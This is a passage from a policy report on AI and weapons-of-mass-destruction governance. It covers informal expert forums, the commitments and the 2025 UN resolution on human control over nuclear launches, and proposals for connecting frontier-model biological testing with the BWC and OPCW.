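Diplomats observed the Trieste meeting, but its organisers described it as a meeting of "only technical experts" (InterAcademy Partnership). None of its 11 officers and main speakers came from an AI company. INHR's dialogue includes diplomats and people from the private sector, although it is unclear whether the diplomats are still serving or whether any participant tests frontier models. The Beijing signatories were mostly scientists, and few of them knew much about the BWC's negotiations.

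Asilomar is the most promising case, because both governments and the AI industry took part. But those categories could include a company lobbyist or a government nuclear physicist, neither of whom could explain a biological test result to the BWC working group. The organisers could settle whether anyone with that expertise attended by publishing participants' job titles without their names, which the Chatham House Rule would allow.

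Spiez came closest in that the people who had run the experiment explained it in person to officials who work on chemical and biological weapons. They came from a small drug-discovery company, not a frontier developer. The BWC's delegates have not had that kind of conversation with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Diplomats attend expert meetings on AI when the subject is close to their work. For example, diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states attended a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm on military AI and nuclear escalation. The people who test models for AI developers may be harder to recruit, because their employers gain little from a discussion they cannot control.

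The other test is whether an official text changed. There is no clear example from the BWC, whose members have not yet adopted the scientific advisory body rehearsed in Trieste. The OPCW, by contrast, held an expert meeting on AI in April 2024 and had an official working group by January 2025. It says the group builds on the momentum of its earlier meetings.

The OPCW convened its own meetings and already had a scientific board that could take up the results. The organisers of the Trieste meeting and INHR's dialogue had good ideas but depended on a government to raise them in a consensus negotiation. More unofficial meetings would not change that, although they could give a willing government better proposals.

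Unofficial talks can be worth holding even if no official text reflects them, since that is a demanding test. The Spiez invitation changed how a company thought about its product and gave thousands of other researchers a reason to rethink their own work. The evidence that these forums spread awareness is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they connect AI testing with treaty decisions.

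### Money, geography and familiar faces

One objection to these forums is that donors decide which subjects they discuss. INHR's work on biology relied on a grant for its military AI dialogue from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The Future of Life Institute supported the nuclear roundtables while campaigning on AI policy. INHR discloses its donor and asked organisations in several countries to endorse the result, which makes it less likely that one sponsor dictated the text. But disclosure does not help with subjects that no donor wants to fund, and chemistry has attracted noticeably less attention than biology.

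Organisers of these meetings also tend to recommend more of them. INHR asks governments to engage in international dialogues, and the hosts of the Asilomar meeting want a standing forum. These recommendations may well be right, but the organisers benefit if others accept them.

Some forums, though not all, can fairly be criticised for drawing on too few regions. INHR lists participants from 13 countries, nine of them European and none in Africa or Latin America. It says the dialogue is open to more countries, and one endorser works partly from Guinea. The Trieste organisers did more to broaden participation, balancing the experts across the UN's five regional groups, helping them obtain visas and holding the online round twice in one day to suit different time zones. The exercise's officers came from countries including Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Iran and Argentina.

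The same people and organisations also appear in several of these forums. Invernizzi co-wrote the 2022 paper and was a vice-chair in Trieste. Concordia AI sent a speaker to the February 2026 briefing for BWC delegates and endorsed INHR's recommendations. INHR cites the Tianjin guidelines on scientists' conduct as a useful precedent. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins, which developed those guidelines with the InterAcademy Partnership, both endorsed INHR's document. When several forums reach the same conclusion, some of the agreement may therefore come from the same people repeating their views.

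Inviting people back is useful because they know the treaties and can check earlier predictions, as the Spiez organisers did with 3D printing. The InterAcademy Partnership nevertheless wants the selection rules for a BWC advisory body to ensure "the continual introduction of new ideas". The Spiez warning supports that advice, because it came from scientists who had never thought about the subject before they were invited.

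## Human control over nuclear launch decisions

Governments have come closer to agreement on AI in nuclear command than on any other link between AI and weapons of mass destruction. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later 118 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, including three that had already promised to keep humans in control.

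### Five stages of command

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. A government that wants to respond before the missile lands has only minutes to detect it, decide what to do and send orders. AI could be used at each of these stages.

| Stage | What AI could do | What human control would require |
|---|---|---|
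| Early warning | Pick out a missile launch in satellite and radar data | Officers who can look at the underlying signals and know how the system tends to fail |
| Analysis | Combine reports to judge whether an attack is under way and who is behind it | A second assessment that uses different sensors and different software |
| Advice | Rank possible responses and predict their results | Advisers who can challenge the ranking, and who always present waiting as an option |
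| Decision | Recommend a launch or, in theory, order one | An authorised leader who has the time and freedom to refuse |
| Transmission of orders | Route and check messages to missile crews | People who confirm that an order is genuine, and no way for software to issue one |

Rautenbach (2022) points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that automation has been part of nuclear control systems for decades. SIPRI (2019) devotes a chapter to Soviet and American automation during the Cold War, including the Soviet "Dead Hand", which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a crew in a bunker still had to act before missiles could be launched.

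*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) argues that deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, would bring larger and different problems than the techniques already in use. Older software follows rules that an engineer wrote and can inspect, whereas a deep-learning model works out its own rules from examples. Because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack, designers would have to train the model on simulations and test launches, and could not be sure how it would respond to a real one.

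A human can make the final choice and still depend almost entirely on machines. Suppose a president hears that 200 missiles are on their way and that she has eight minutes to decide. Only she can order a launch, but she can't verify the attack herself. If one program has filtered the satellite data, matched it with the radar data and drafted the list of responses, her advisers may all be repeating the same error. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports a related fear among experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" the system and lead to a hasty launch.

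Most alarms would be false because real attacks are so rare, as in the search for hidden weapons laboratories. Suppose a warning system gives one convincing false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. An officer who doubted every alarm would nearly always be right. But the system would also have correctly reported no attack on thousands of days, so its users would learn to trust it. In a political crisis a real attack becomes more likely, so the officer would have less reason to doubt an alarm just when a mistake would be easiest to make.

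AI could also make nuclear command safer. Rautenbach thinks machine learning might reduce human error and bias in a crisis, although he warns that its own flaws could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". NTI thinks AI could improve early warning and make communication more reliable. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) adds that many of the benefits and risks come from the same features of the technology. For example, a system that confirms an attack sooner gives a leader more time to think, unless her government uses the extra time to plan a faster launch.

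### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

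The Petrov case is limited evidence that a human in the system prevents disaster, though people often cite it as proof. His job was to report warnings, not to decide on a launch, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Much of the story comes from his own recollections, which became public years later. The system did not use modern AI, and one officer's good judgement is too little to estimate how often others would have done the same. Humans can also wrongly dismiss a real warning.

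The incident is better evidence about what makes a human check useful. Petrov had information from outside the satellite system and a reason to think the system might be wrong. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single "attack confirmed" before he saw either, he would have had less information with which to judge the warning, even though a human would still have been reviewing it.

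### The promises from 2022 to 2024

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. They made the commitment in a paper for that year's review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The United States made a similar commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. Russia and China did not join the three-country statement.

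The United States then tried to spread the idea through a political declaration on military AI. The first version, in February 2023, included the nuclear promise, but the version other governments endorsed that November did not. The declaration is not legally binding, but Reinhold and colleagues note that it could help form customary law (unwritten rules that bind states) if governments followed it because they believed the law required them to.

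A separate series of summits, REAIM, deals with the responsible military use of AI. China joined the "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a "blueprint for action" that repeated the 2022 nuclear wording almost exactly, but China did not. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its declaration, and that the United States and China both declined.

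On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had rejected the Seoul blueprint, which also contained the principle of human control. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to deal with the United States directly. The Lima wording is also narrower than the 2022 formula, which covers the warning and advice that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. A government could completely automate its early warning and analysis and still keep the Lima promise.

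The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council had discussed nuclear command in the unofficial roundtables that began in 2022. American and Chinese officials also held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. These meetings probably helped each side learn what the other could accept, but it would be hard to show that they produced the statement, because the United States had already adopted a stronger version of the principle in 2022.

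### The resolution of December 2025

Mexico brought the subject to the General Assembly in a resolution it drafted with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, after consultations that began in July 2025. Introducing the text in the First Committee, Mexico stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-generated record.

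The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than either earlier promise because it demands human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just the launch decision or "critical" actions. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that explain how they put human control into practice and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments are to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums. The text takes note of the Lima statement and the British and French position.

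The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations press release. Eight countries also voted against the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda.

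China probably abstained. It was not among the nine opponents, and it is unlikely to have voted in favour, because Egypt complained after the committee vote that the nuclear-weapon states had "elected to turn their back" on Mexico's attempts at compromise. Abstention would also fit a government that accepts the principle but prefers to discuss it with Washington.

### Why supporters of human control voted no

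On 31 October 2025, France explained the vote for itself, Britain and the United States in three sentences of a long statement on nuclear resolutions. Their reason was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI (France, *Explanation of vote*, 2025). They then repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word, which showed that the Trump administration had kept the commitment, although it opposes international governance of AI elsewhere.

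The complaint about benefits is accurate, because the resolution mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it could make early warning or communications more reliable. Other governments made the same criticism without voting no. Australia wanted more balance but voted in favour, and Japan abstained. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland says the text could have included more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but it also supported the resolution.

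The missing benefits alone seem a weak reason for three governments to oppose a principle they hold. They may also have disliked the wider wording, which could cover ordinary software that routes messages or schedules maintenance. They may have worried that publishing how human control works might reveal something useful to an enemy, although the resolution allows for national security. Or they may have objected to a demand that came mostly from countries without nuclear weapons. The three governments gave none of these reasons, so these are guesses.

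Russia objected more openly. It called the resolution premature and said that separating AI in nuclear command from wider strategic stability was counterproductive. In its view, the discussion belongs mainly to states with nuclear weapons. It also pointed out that countries have not agreed on definitions of artificial intelligence or human control, so they could interpret any promise differently.

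Russia is right that definitions are lacking. Switzerland, which supported the resolution, also said it did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons. Switzerland abstained on a paragraph about technical failures because it mixed general computer problems, such as hacking, with weaknesses specific to AI. But the lack of definitions is a reason to start talks on them, as the resolution encouraged, and it did not stop Biden and Xi from agreeing on a sentence about human control. Russia's claim that nuclear-armed states should lead is more convincing as a description of who can solve the problem than as an argument for excluding other states, which would also suffer from a mistaken launch.

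Egypt voted in favour but had the opposite complaint. It regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in an attempt to win over nuclear-armed states, which still refused to support it. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, likewise argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

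### The NPT review and the Trump–Xi talks

The NPT review conference in New York in spring 2026 was an obvious place to take up the subject, because five of the treaty's members have nuclear weapons and almost all the others had just debated Mexico's resolution. But the conference ended in May without consensus, according to a Japanese-led resolution reported by Jiji Press (2026). The members therefore agreed on nothing about AI, though individual delegations may have raised it. AI was not necessarily the cause of the failure, since NPT reviews had also failed in 2015 over the Middle East and in 2022 over Ukraine.

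Mexico's resolution had put nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for that autumn, though it is unclear whether any government proposed a follow-up text. India, which is outside the NPT, acknowledged in its October statement to the First Committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. India also asked for support for its long-standing resolution on taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Taking weapons off high alert would do more for human control than most statements about AI, because leaders with hours rather than minutes to decide have more ways to check a warning. But 50 countries voted against India's resolution in 2025.

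The United States and China discussed AI again when President Donald Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. The next day the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", while China calls it an AI dialogue in its statement.

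The new channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis if the two governments decided to use it that way. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese military network by accident, for instance, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack, though China would still have to believe the explanation. Two countries that mistrust each other need both a rule for their own forces, which the Lima statement sets, and an incident channel for dealing with what happens after something has gone wrong.

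### Could the same approach work for chemical and biological misuse?

Several conditions made the nuclear commitment easier to reach. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so two presidents could cover a large part of the problem in one sentence. The commitment is easy to state and remember. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake or take away their power to decide. The commitment also required little change, since the United States, Britain and France described it as their existing policy.

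Nobody can verify that humans control launch decisions, however. Inspectors can count missiles, but from outside, a leader who weighs the evidence looks the same as one who approves whatever the computer recommends. Nuclear-armed states will not let rivals examine their command systems, and a government could change the software the day after an inspection. The IAEA has no role in verifying this. Other countries can expect at most indirect evidence, such as published doctrine or an explanation of how officers train to question a warning. The European Leadership Network suggests that governments discuss keeping human control while unofficial talks work on practical ways to assure it.

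As with human control over nuclear launch decisions, governments have a common interest in preventing chemical and biological misuse of AI. Governments that disagree about much else say terrorists must not have these weapons, and they have already accepted a duty to prevent this under Resolution 1540. Verification also presents some of the same difficulties, since even the OPCW's inspectors cannot check what a chatbot tells its users.

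A promise about private misuse of AI would require more of a government than the nuclear promise did, because it would cover far more actors. Only a few companies build the most capable models, but millions of people use them, and anyone can download many of the specialised biological tools. A president can give orders to his own missile forces, but he may need new laws to control the companies, and he can't promise how a stranger will use a program that is already on the internet. The promise could also cost the country's companies money.

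Any ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would also be harder to write. The rule that a human decides on nuclear launches takes one sentence, even if its meaning at the earlier stages is disputed. To apply a rule that AI must not help anyone make a biological weapon, a developer has to decide how its model should answer thousands of questions about ordinary biology, most of them from students, doctors and researchers. The nuclear statement avoided this problem by regulating the decision rather than the technology.

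State weapons programmes are a closer match, because a government would again be making a promise about its own conduct. The presidents of the United States and China could affirm that neither country will use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. This would add little to the law, since the two conventions already prohibit developing them, and it would be as hard to verify as the nuclear statement. Its main use would be to give officials on both sides permission to discuss the subject.

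The nuclear case has done less to connect institutions than its success might suggest. Some meetings have brought specialists together. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, with money from the Future of Life Institute, held a roundtable for nuclear experts, AI specialists and government officials, described in its *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). But two presidents made the main agreement outside the AI summits and NPT meetings. AI safety institutes test commercial models and have no access to nuclear command systems, and the UN's scientific panel is not permitted to study military AI. Officials who want to copy the approach for biology have a useful example of a short political promise, but no joint body that could take up the next problem.

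## Proposals to connect AI testing with the weapons treaties

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic included a ban on AI-made biological weapons in his proposals to the Security Council, as the kind of narrow agreement he thought governments should try first (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). Making such weapons is already illegal, with or without AI. How much a new ban would add depends on the gaps in existing rules, especially whether the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) covers releasing an AI model that materially helps someone else make a weapon.

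### Does the BWC reach AI models?

Article I bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in ...". An AI model is not an agent or a toxin. It is also hard to classify as banned equipment, because the quoted phrase describes devices that use an agent, such as a spray tank, and not tools that help someone design or grow one.

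The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* notes that whether an activity breaches the convention depends on its purpose. Article I forbids governments to develop biological weapons as well as to have them. If a government trained a model to design a pathogen for war, the training would be part of a weapons programme and would probably violate Article I even before anyone had grown the pathogen. A company that trains a similar model to find medicines has no such purpose.

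Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". Its ban on assistance is narrower, covering help to states, groups of states and international organisations but not mentioning individuals or terrorist groups, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping "anyone". Resolution 1540 fills this gap by forbidding governments to support non-state actors who seek the weapons. A government that gave an AI model to another country's biological weapons programme, knowing what it was for, would very likely breach Article III. If a public laboratory published a model for vaccine research and a weapons programme later downloaded it, the laboratory's government probably would not be in breach, although the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't define assistance.

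Article IV of the BWC applies to companies indirectly, by requiring governments to "prohibit and prevent" the acts listed in Article I. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the treaty's duties as obligations of conduct, which would mean that a government must make a real effort but does not automatically break the treaty when a criminal succeeds. The paper also argues that governments should update their laws to cover synthetic agents, and the same argument extends to AI. If a government knew that a company on its territory was offering weapon-makers substantial help and did nothing, other members could reasonably say it had failed in its duty. But Article IV concerns weapons made on a state's own territory or under its control, so it gives the United States no clear duty towards a country where someone uses an American model to make a toxin.

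The company itself is subject to national criminal law, which usually requires knowledge or intent, so a developer that released a model in good faith would rarely be guilty of a weapons offence.

| Conduct | Law today | What a new rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| A state uses AI to make a biological weapon | Forbidden by Article I | Emphasis only |
| A state knowingly gives a model to another state's weapons programme | Very likely forbidden by Article III | A definition of assistance that names AI models |
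| A terrorist uses a chatbot to make a toxin | Forbidden by the national laws that Article IV and Resolution 1540 require | Emphasis only |
| A company releases a model without testing it for weapons risks | Left to national law | A duty to test |
| A company releases a model that crossed a threshold, without safeguards | Unclear, and dependent on national law | A duty to add safeguards, report the result or withhold the model |

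Some people want to rewrite the convention. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a student and early-career competition, argues that technology is outpacing the treaty's definition of a biological weapon and leaving an "accountability vacuum". The definition still works, but there is a gap in accountability for the people who supply the tools. Reopening the definition would give any government that dislikes it a chance to narrow it.

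An easier option is for members to agree on an additional understanding in 2027 that Article IV's duty of prevention extends to AI models that materially help weapon-makers. They could leave each government to decide how to regulate its companies. Review conferences have already produced more than 140 such understandings about how to apply the convention, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. These are not legally binding, but they guide how members carry out their duties.

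### A ban, and the standards behind it

In his briefing to the Council, Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, evaluation systems that keep pace with AI, and common global standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

To create the ban, a government would have to draft a text, choose a forum and win enough support. Countries would then write the rule into national law. If the text banned only the use of AI to make biological weapons, it would repeat what the BWC and Resolution 1540 already require. It might still be useful as a public commitment, but it would not oblige developers to do anything. To change what companies do, the agreement would have to require governments to regulate testing and release, so it would no longer be narrow.

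*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* calls for binding agreements on AI that would also cover biological threats, with flexible modules and a way to settle disputes. The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety made a narrower proposal when they met in London in April 2026. According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), they wanted states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing it, including through tiered oversight and coordinated screening of DNA orders. Governments could agree to most of this without a treaty.

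Shared evaluation standards may matter more than the ban, because a rule about dangerous models would achieve little if countries measure danger differently. The European Union applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. China has five tiers of risk and puts AI for designing pathogens in one of the top two. A specialised biological tool could therefore be strictly regulated in China but fall below the European threshold.

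Experts would first have to agree on what to test and how to score it, and then on what each score should lead to. INHR, the non-profit group that circulated recommendations at the BWC in 2025, wants governments to work with companies to develop harmless substitute experiments, so that testers do not create a dangerous organism to prove that a model can help make one. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, asked the United States to require tests specifically for chemical weapons, which would help address the neglect of chemistry.

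A single pass mark is unlikely to work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum, because users still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A scale with several levels would describe this better, but governments would have more to disagree about, since each level would need its own safeguards.

American export law could hinder even technical cooperation. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warned that biological evaluations might violate export controls even when American companies run them inside the United States. Sharing the methods with a foreign institute would increase that risk. The US government could fix this on its own with a licence or an exemption.

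### Briefings, an expert group and confidential reports

AI safety institutes could brief BWC and OPCW meetings at little cost, explaining how they test models, what the published results mean and how confident they are. These briefings would be easier to organise if every government named one agency as its official technical contact on AI and biological safety, as INHR has proposed. That agency would link the government's security, health and AI offices and deal with other countries. The BWC's secretariat would then know whom to invite, and a delegate from a country without an AI institute would know whom to call.

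A briefing at a side event doesn't require a treaty decision, and even the United States might agree to such a briefing. When White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global regulation in the Council, he also said the Council should focus on "sharing best practices to build domestic capacity", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

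A joint expert group would be more permanent. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* suggests multinational groups that regularly assess risks, coordinate responses to crises and advise on how to apply the treaties. Scientists serving as individuals can assess risks and give advice, but responding to a crisis requires officials who can give orders. The temporary groups in the BWC's draft science mechanism would be well suited to the scientific work. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that in August delegations made measurable progress on this mechanism but still disagreed deeply about controls on technology transfers.

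If the BWC's member states cannot agree, institutes and the OPCW's scientists could form an informal group on their own. Nobody could veto it, but governments could ignore it.

Confidential reporting would deal with individual models. Amodei asked the Council for international reporting of serious safety incidents, but such a system might not cover a model that crosses a threshold in a test, because nobody has been harmed. In the simplest arrangement, the developer would tell an institute in its own country, which would check the result and send a short notice to selected governments. TIME published a related proposal for partnerships in which staff with security clearances combine government intelligence with companies' data about suspicious users.

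The first stage needs a national law, or at least a firm agreement with each developer. The EU already requires incident reports from providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement that developers report incidents or submit models for review before release.

### An understanding between Washington and Beijing

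Heslop and Keep argued in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* that the two governments should begin their AI talks with chemical and biological weapons, because neither wants terrorist groups to have AI that helps them build such weapons. This is still a good reason to start there. The two countries also have most of the leading developers, so they could address much of the problem without waiting for anyone else.

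Unofficial groups from the United States and China have explored possible areas of agreement. In February 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published a seven-point statement on biosecurity, which NTI said the two chairs of their dialogue had signed. Theَ signatories reaffirmed that nobody should ever create mirror life, the hypothetical organisms that worried the UN's advisory board, and asked for national and international frameworks to guard against the risk (NTI (2026)). The US and Chinese governments could take the same approach with AI, since agreeing on one thing that nobody should build is easier than agreeing on how to regulate a whole technology.

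In an official understanding, each government could affirm that it will not use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, promise to prevent private actors from doing so, and name an office to receive warnings from the other. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 could carry these warnings if both sides agreed to use it for test results as well as accidents.

### Inspections for AI

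The most ambitious proposals would verify compliance with an AI agreement as inspectors do for some weapons treaties. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arrangements, including the IAEA, the OPCW and the BWC, and concluded that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a gradual route. An international body of AI safety authorities would first make sure that countries register models, disclose information and set "tripwires" (agreed warning signs that trigger action). The body could adopt verification methods later.

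Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for designing such a body. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and an AI body might need a similar arrangement to keep the leading AI powers as members. It would also have to protect trade secrets, since the United States once rejected a method of verifying compliance with the BWC partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

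The same cases show how much inspectors can miss. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the BWC had no means to detect. The IAEA had inspectors, but an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. An AI agreement would probably depend on insiders too, so protecting employees who report violations could be as useful as some of the inspections.

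AI models are also harder to count than nuclear material. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without removing anything from the original. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* identifies the design of verification, not the prohibition itself, as the central unsolved problem. Inspectors might do better to check a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the agreed tests and kept its safeguards on.

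Governments can also leave a treaty. BWC members may withdraw with three months' notice, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), but none has done so, even though the United States and Russia accuse each other of violations. A violator risks little by staying in a treaty without inspections. An AI agreement with inspections would put its members under more pressure to leave, as Russia showed when it suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023.

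The table compares the seven proposals. The costs are rough judgements, not published budgets.

| Proposal | Main advocates | Consent required | Cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-made biological weapons | Amodei | Countries that join a treaty, or nine Security Council votes and no veto | Low for a bare ban, much higher if it regulates developers | Proposed in a speech; the United States opposes global regulation |
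| Institute briefings to the BWC and OPCW | INHR, through national contact points | The institute and a host | Travel and staff time | The EU's AI Office took part in one BWC briefing |
| Shared evaluation standards | Amodei, INHR | Institutes for methods, governments for binding levels | Several years of expert work | Institutes compare methods; the Seoul plan for thresholds produced no public result |
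| Confidential reports of crossings | Amodei for incidents, INHR for threat information | National law, then an agreement among governments | Secure systems and cleared staff | The EU requires incident reports; no global system exists |
| Joint expert group | *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* | BWC consensus, or only the participants if informal | A small secretariat | BWC members are due to decide on a science mechanism in December |
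| US–China understanding | Heslop and Keep | Two governments | Low | Unofficial statement published; official AI dialogue announced |
| Verification of AI agreements | Wasil and colleagues | Every country with a leading developer, at a minimum | An inspectorate | Research only |

### One threshold crossing from start to finish

Suppose a company in California tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives biology graduates substantial help with a dangerous virus, more than the company's own threshold allows. Today the company would add safeguards or delay the release. It might also tell the American institute and publish a summary. The BWC's members would learn of the finding from that summary, if at all.

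If all seven proposals were in force, events might go like this:

1. **The company scores the result.** It uses the shared scale, so an institute in London or Beijing would understand the score in the same way. The company restricts the model while it checks.
2. **It reports to the American institute.** The institute receives the full test records in confidence and repeats the most important tests. It keeps anything that could help an attacker.
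3. **The institute warns a few other governments.** Its notice describes the kind of user the model helps, how confident the testers are and which safeguards work. It leaves out the virus, the questions and the answers.
4. **Washington uses its channel to Beijing.** Other developers will probably reach the same ability within months, whatever the first one does (Lawfare), so Chinese officials have reason to check their own companies' models.
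5. **The expert group looks for a pattern.** It compares several anonymous notices and advises whether governments need better DNA screening or disease surveillance. It does not decide what happens to the model.
6. **The institute briefs the BWC.** All the members hear the general finding, after the safeguards are in place.
7. **Inspectors visit the company.** They check that it ran the tests and applied the safeguards it reported.

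The BWC's members could lawfully discuss the finding, ask the United States how it is meeting its duties under Article IV, and adopt a recommendation by consensus. They could not order the company to hand over the model or stop its release. The OPCW would have no role in a case about a virus. If the model helped with ricin instead, both conventions would apply, because ricin is both a toxin and a listed chemical. The OPCW could then give technical advice, but its inspectors' powers would cover only chemicals and the places that make them, not the software.

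The ban would matter only if someone used the model to make a weapon, or if the ban included duties to regulate developers. If it included such duties and the American government refused to make the company act, inspectors could report this to the agreement's members and perhaps to the Security Council, much as the IAEA does because it cannot impose penalties itself. The process would stop at the Council, where the United States has a veto.

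Suspicion of a state weapons programme would be handled differently but could also reach the UN Security Council. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Council under Article VI, as Russia did in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. The UAE Mission to the UN pointed out that no state had used the article before and urged the Council to be prudent. The Council did not approve the investigation Russia wanted.

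In the California case, one company and a few governments do most of the practical work before the treaty bodies hear of it. The treaty bodies then share the general lesson with countries that received no notice, and press each government to explain what it has done domestically.

### Lewis's case against an agreement

James Lewis (2026) thinks calls for a formal agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, published his paper, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, about three weeks before Amodei spoke. Lewis argues that governments need a shared sense of danger before they will bargain. American and Soviet leaders made a series of arms agreements because they remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI has produced no comparable fear. The BWC is a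 partial counterexample, because governments agreed on it in 1972 without a biological disaster to frighten them. But they left out inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, which suggests that an agreement made without shared fear may not be effective.

Lewis also doubted that China and Russia would seriously discuss AI's risks with the United States. Less than a month later, Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue, which weakens his point about China. But a dialogue falls well short of a negotiation, and Kratsios's speech to the Council supports Lewis's view that the main powers have little interest in formal agreements.

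He would keep the talks small. He argues that each extra participant makes agreement harder, that the UN's membership is too broad, and that including companies as equals with governments risks "turning negotiations into seminars". The argument is persuasive for any deal that limits what the United States and China can build. It is less persuasive for terrorism, because an agreement between two countries leaves an attacker free to work in a third. Resolution 1540 shows one way around this problem, since the 15 members of the Security Council agreed on a rule that binds all UN member states. Seminar-style discussions with companies are also useful if the aim is to explain a test result.

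Lewis warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow American companies, and recalls that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A country could manipulate an AI threshold based on computing power in the same way. A threshold based on how much a model helps users develop weapons of mass destruction would be harder to manipulate if the two countries could check each other's tests. Neither has agreed to this.

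On verification, he notes that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, because the same equipment can grow dangerous microbes. He also cites the 1998 American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, after soil samples seemed to show weapons production. He writes that the suspected weapons were biological; they were chemical, though a mistaken strike would have been as bad either way. This is a strong argument against inspections and accusations based on thin evidence, but not against briefings or common tests, which don't involve accusing anyone.

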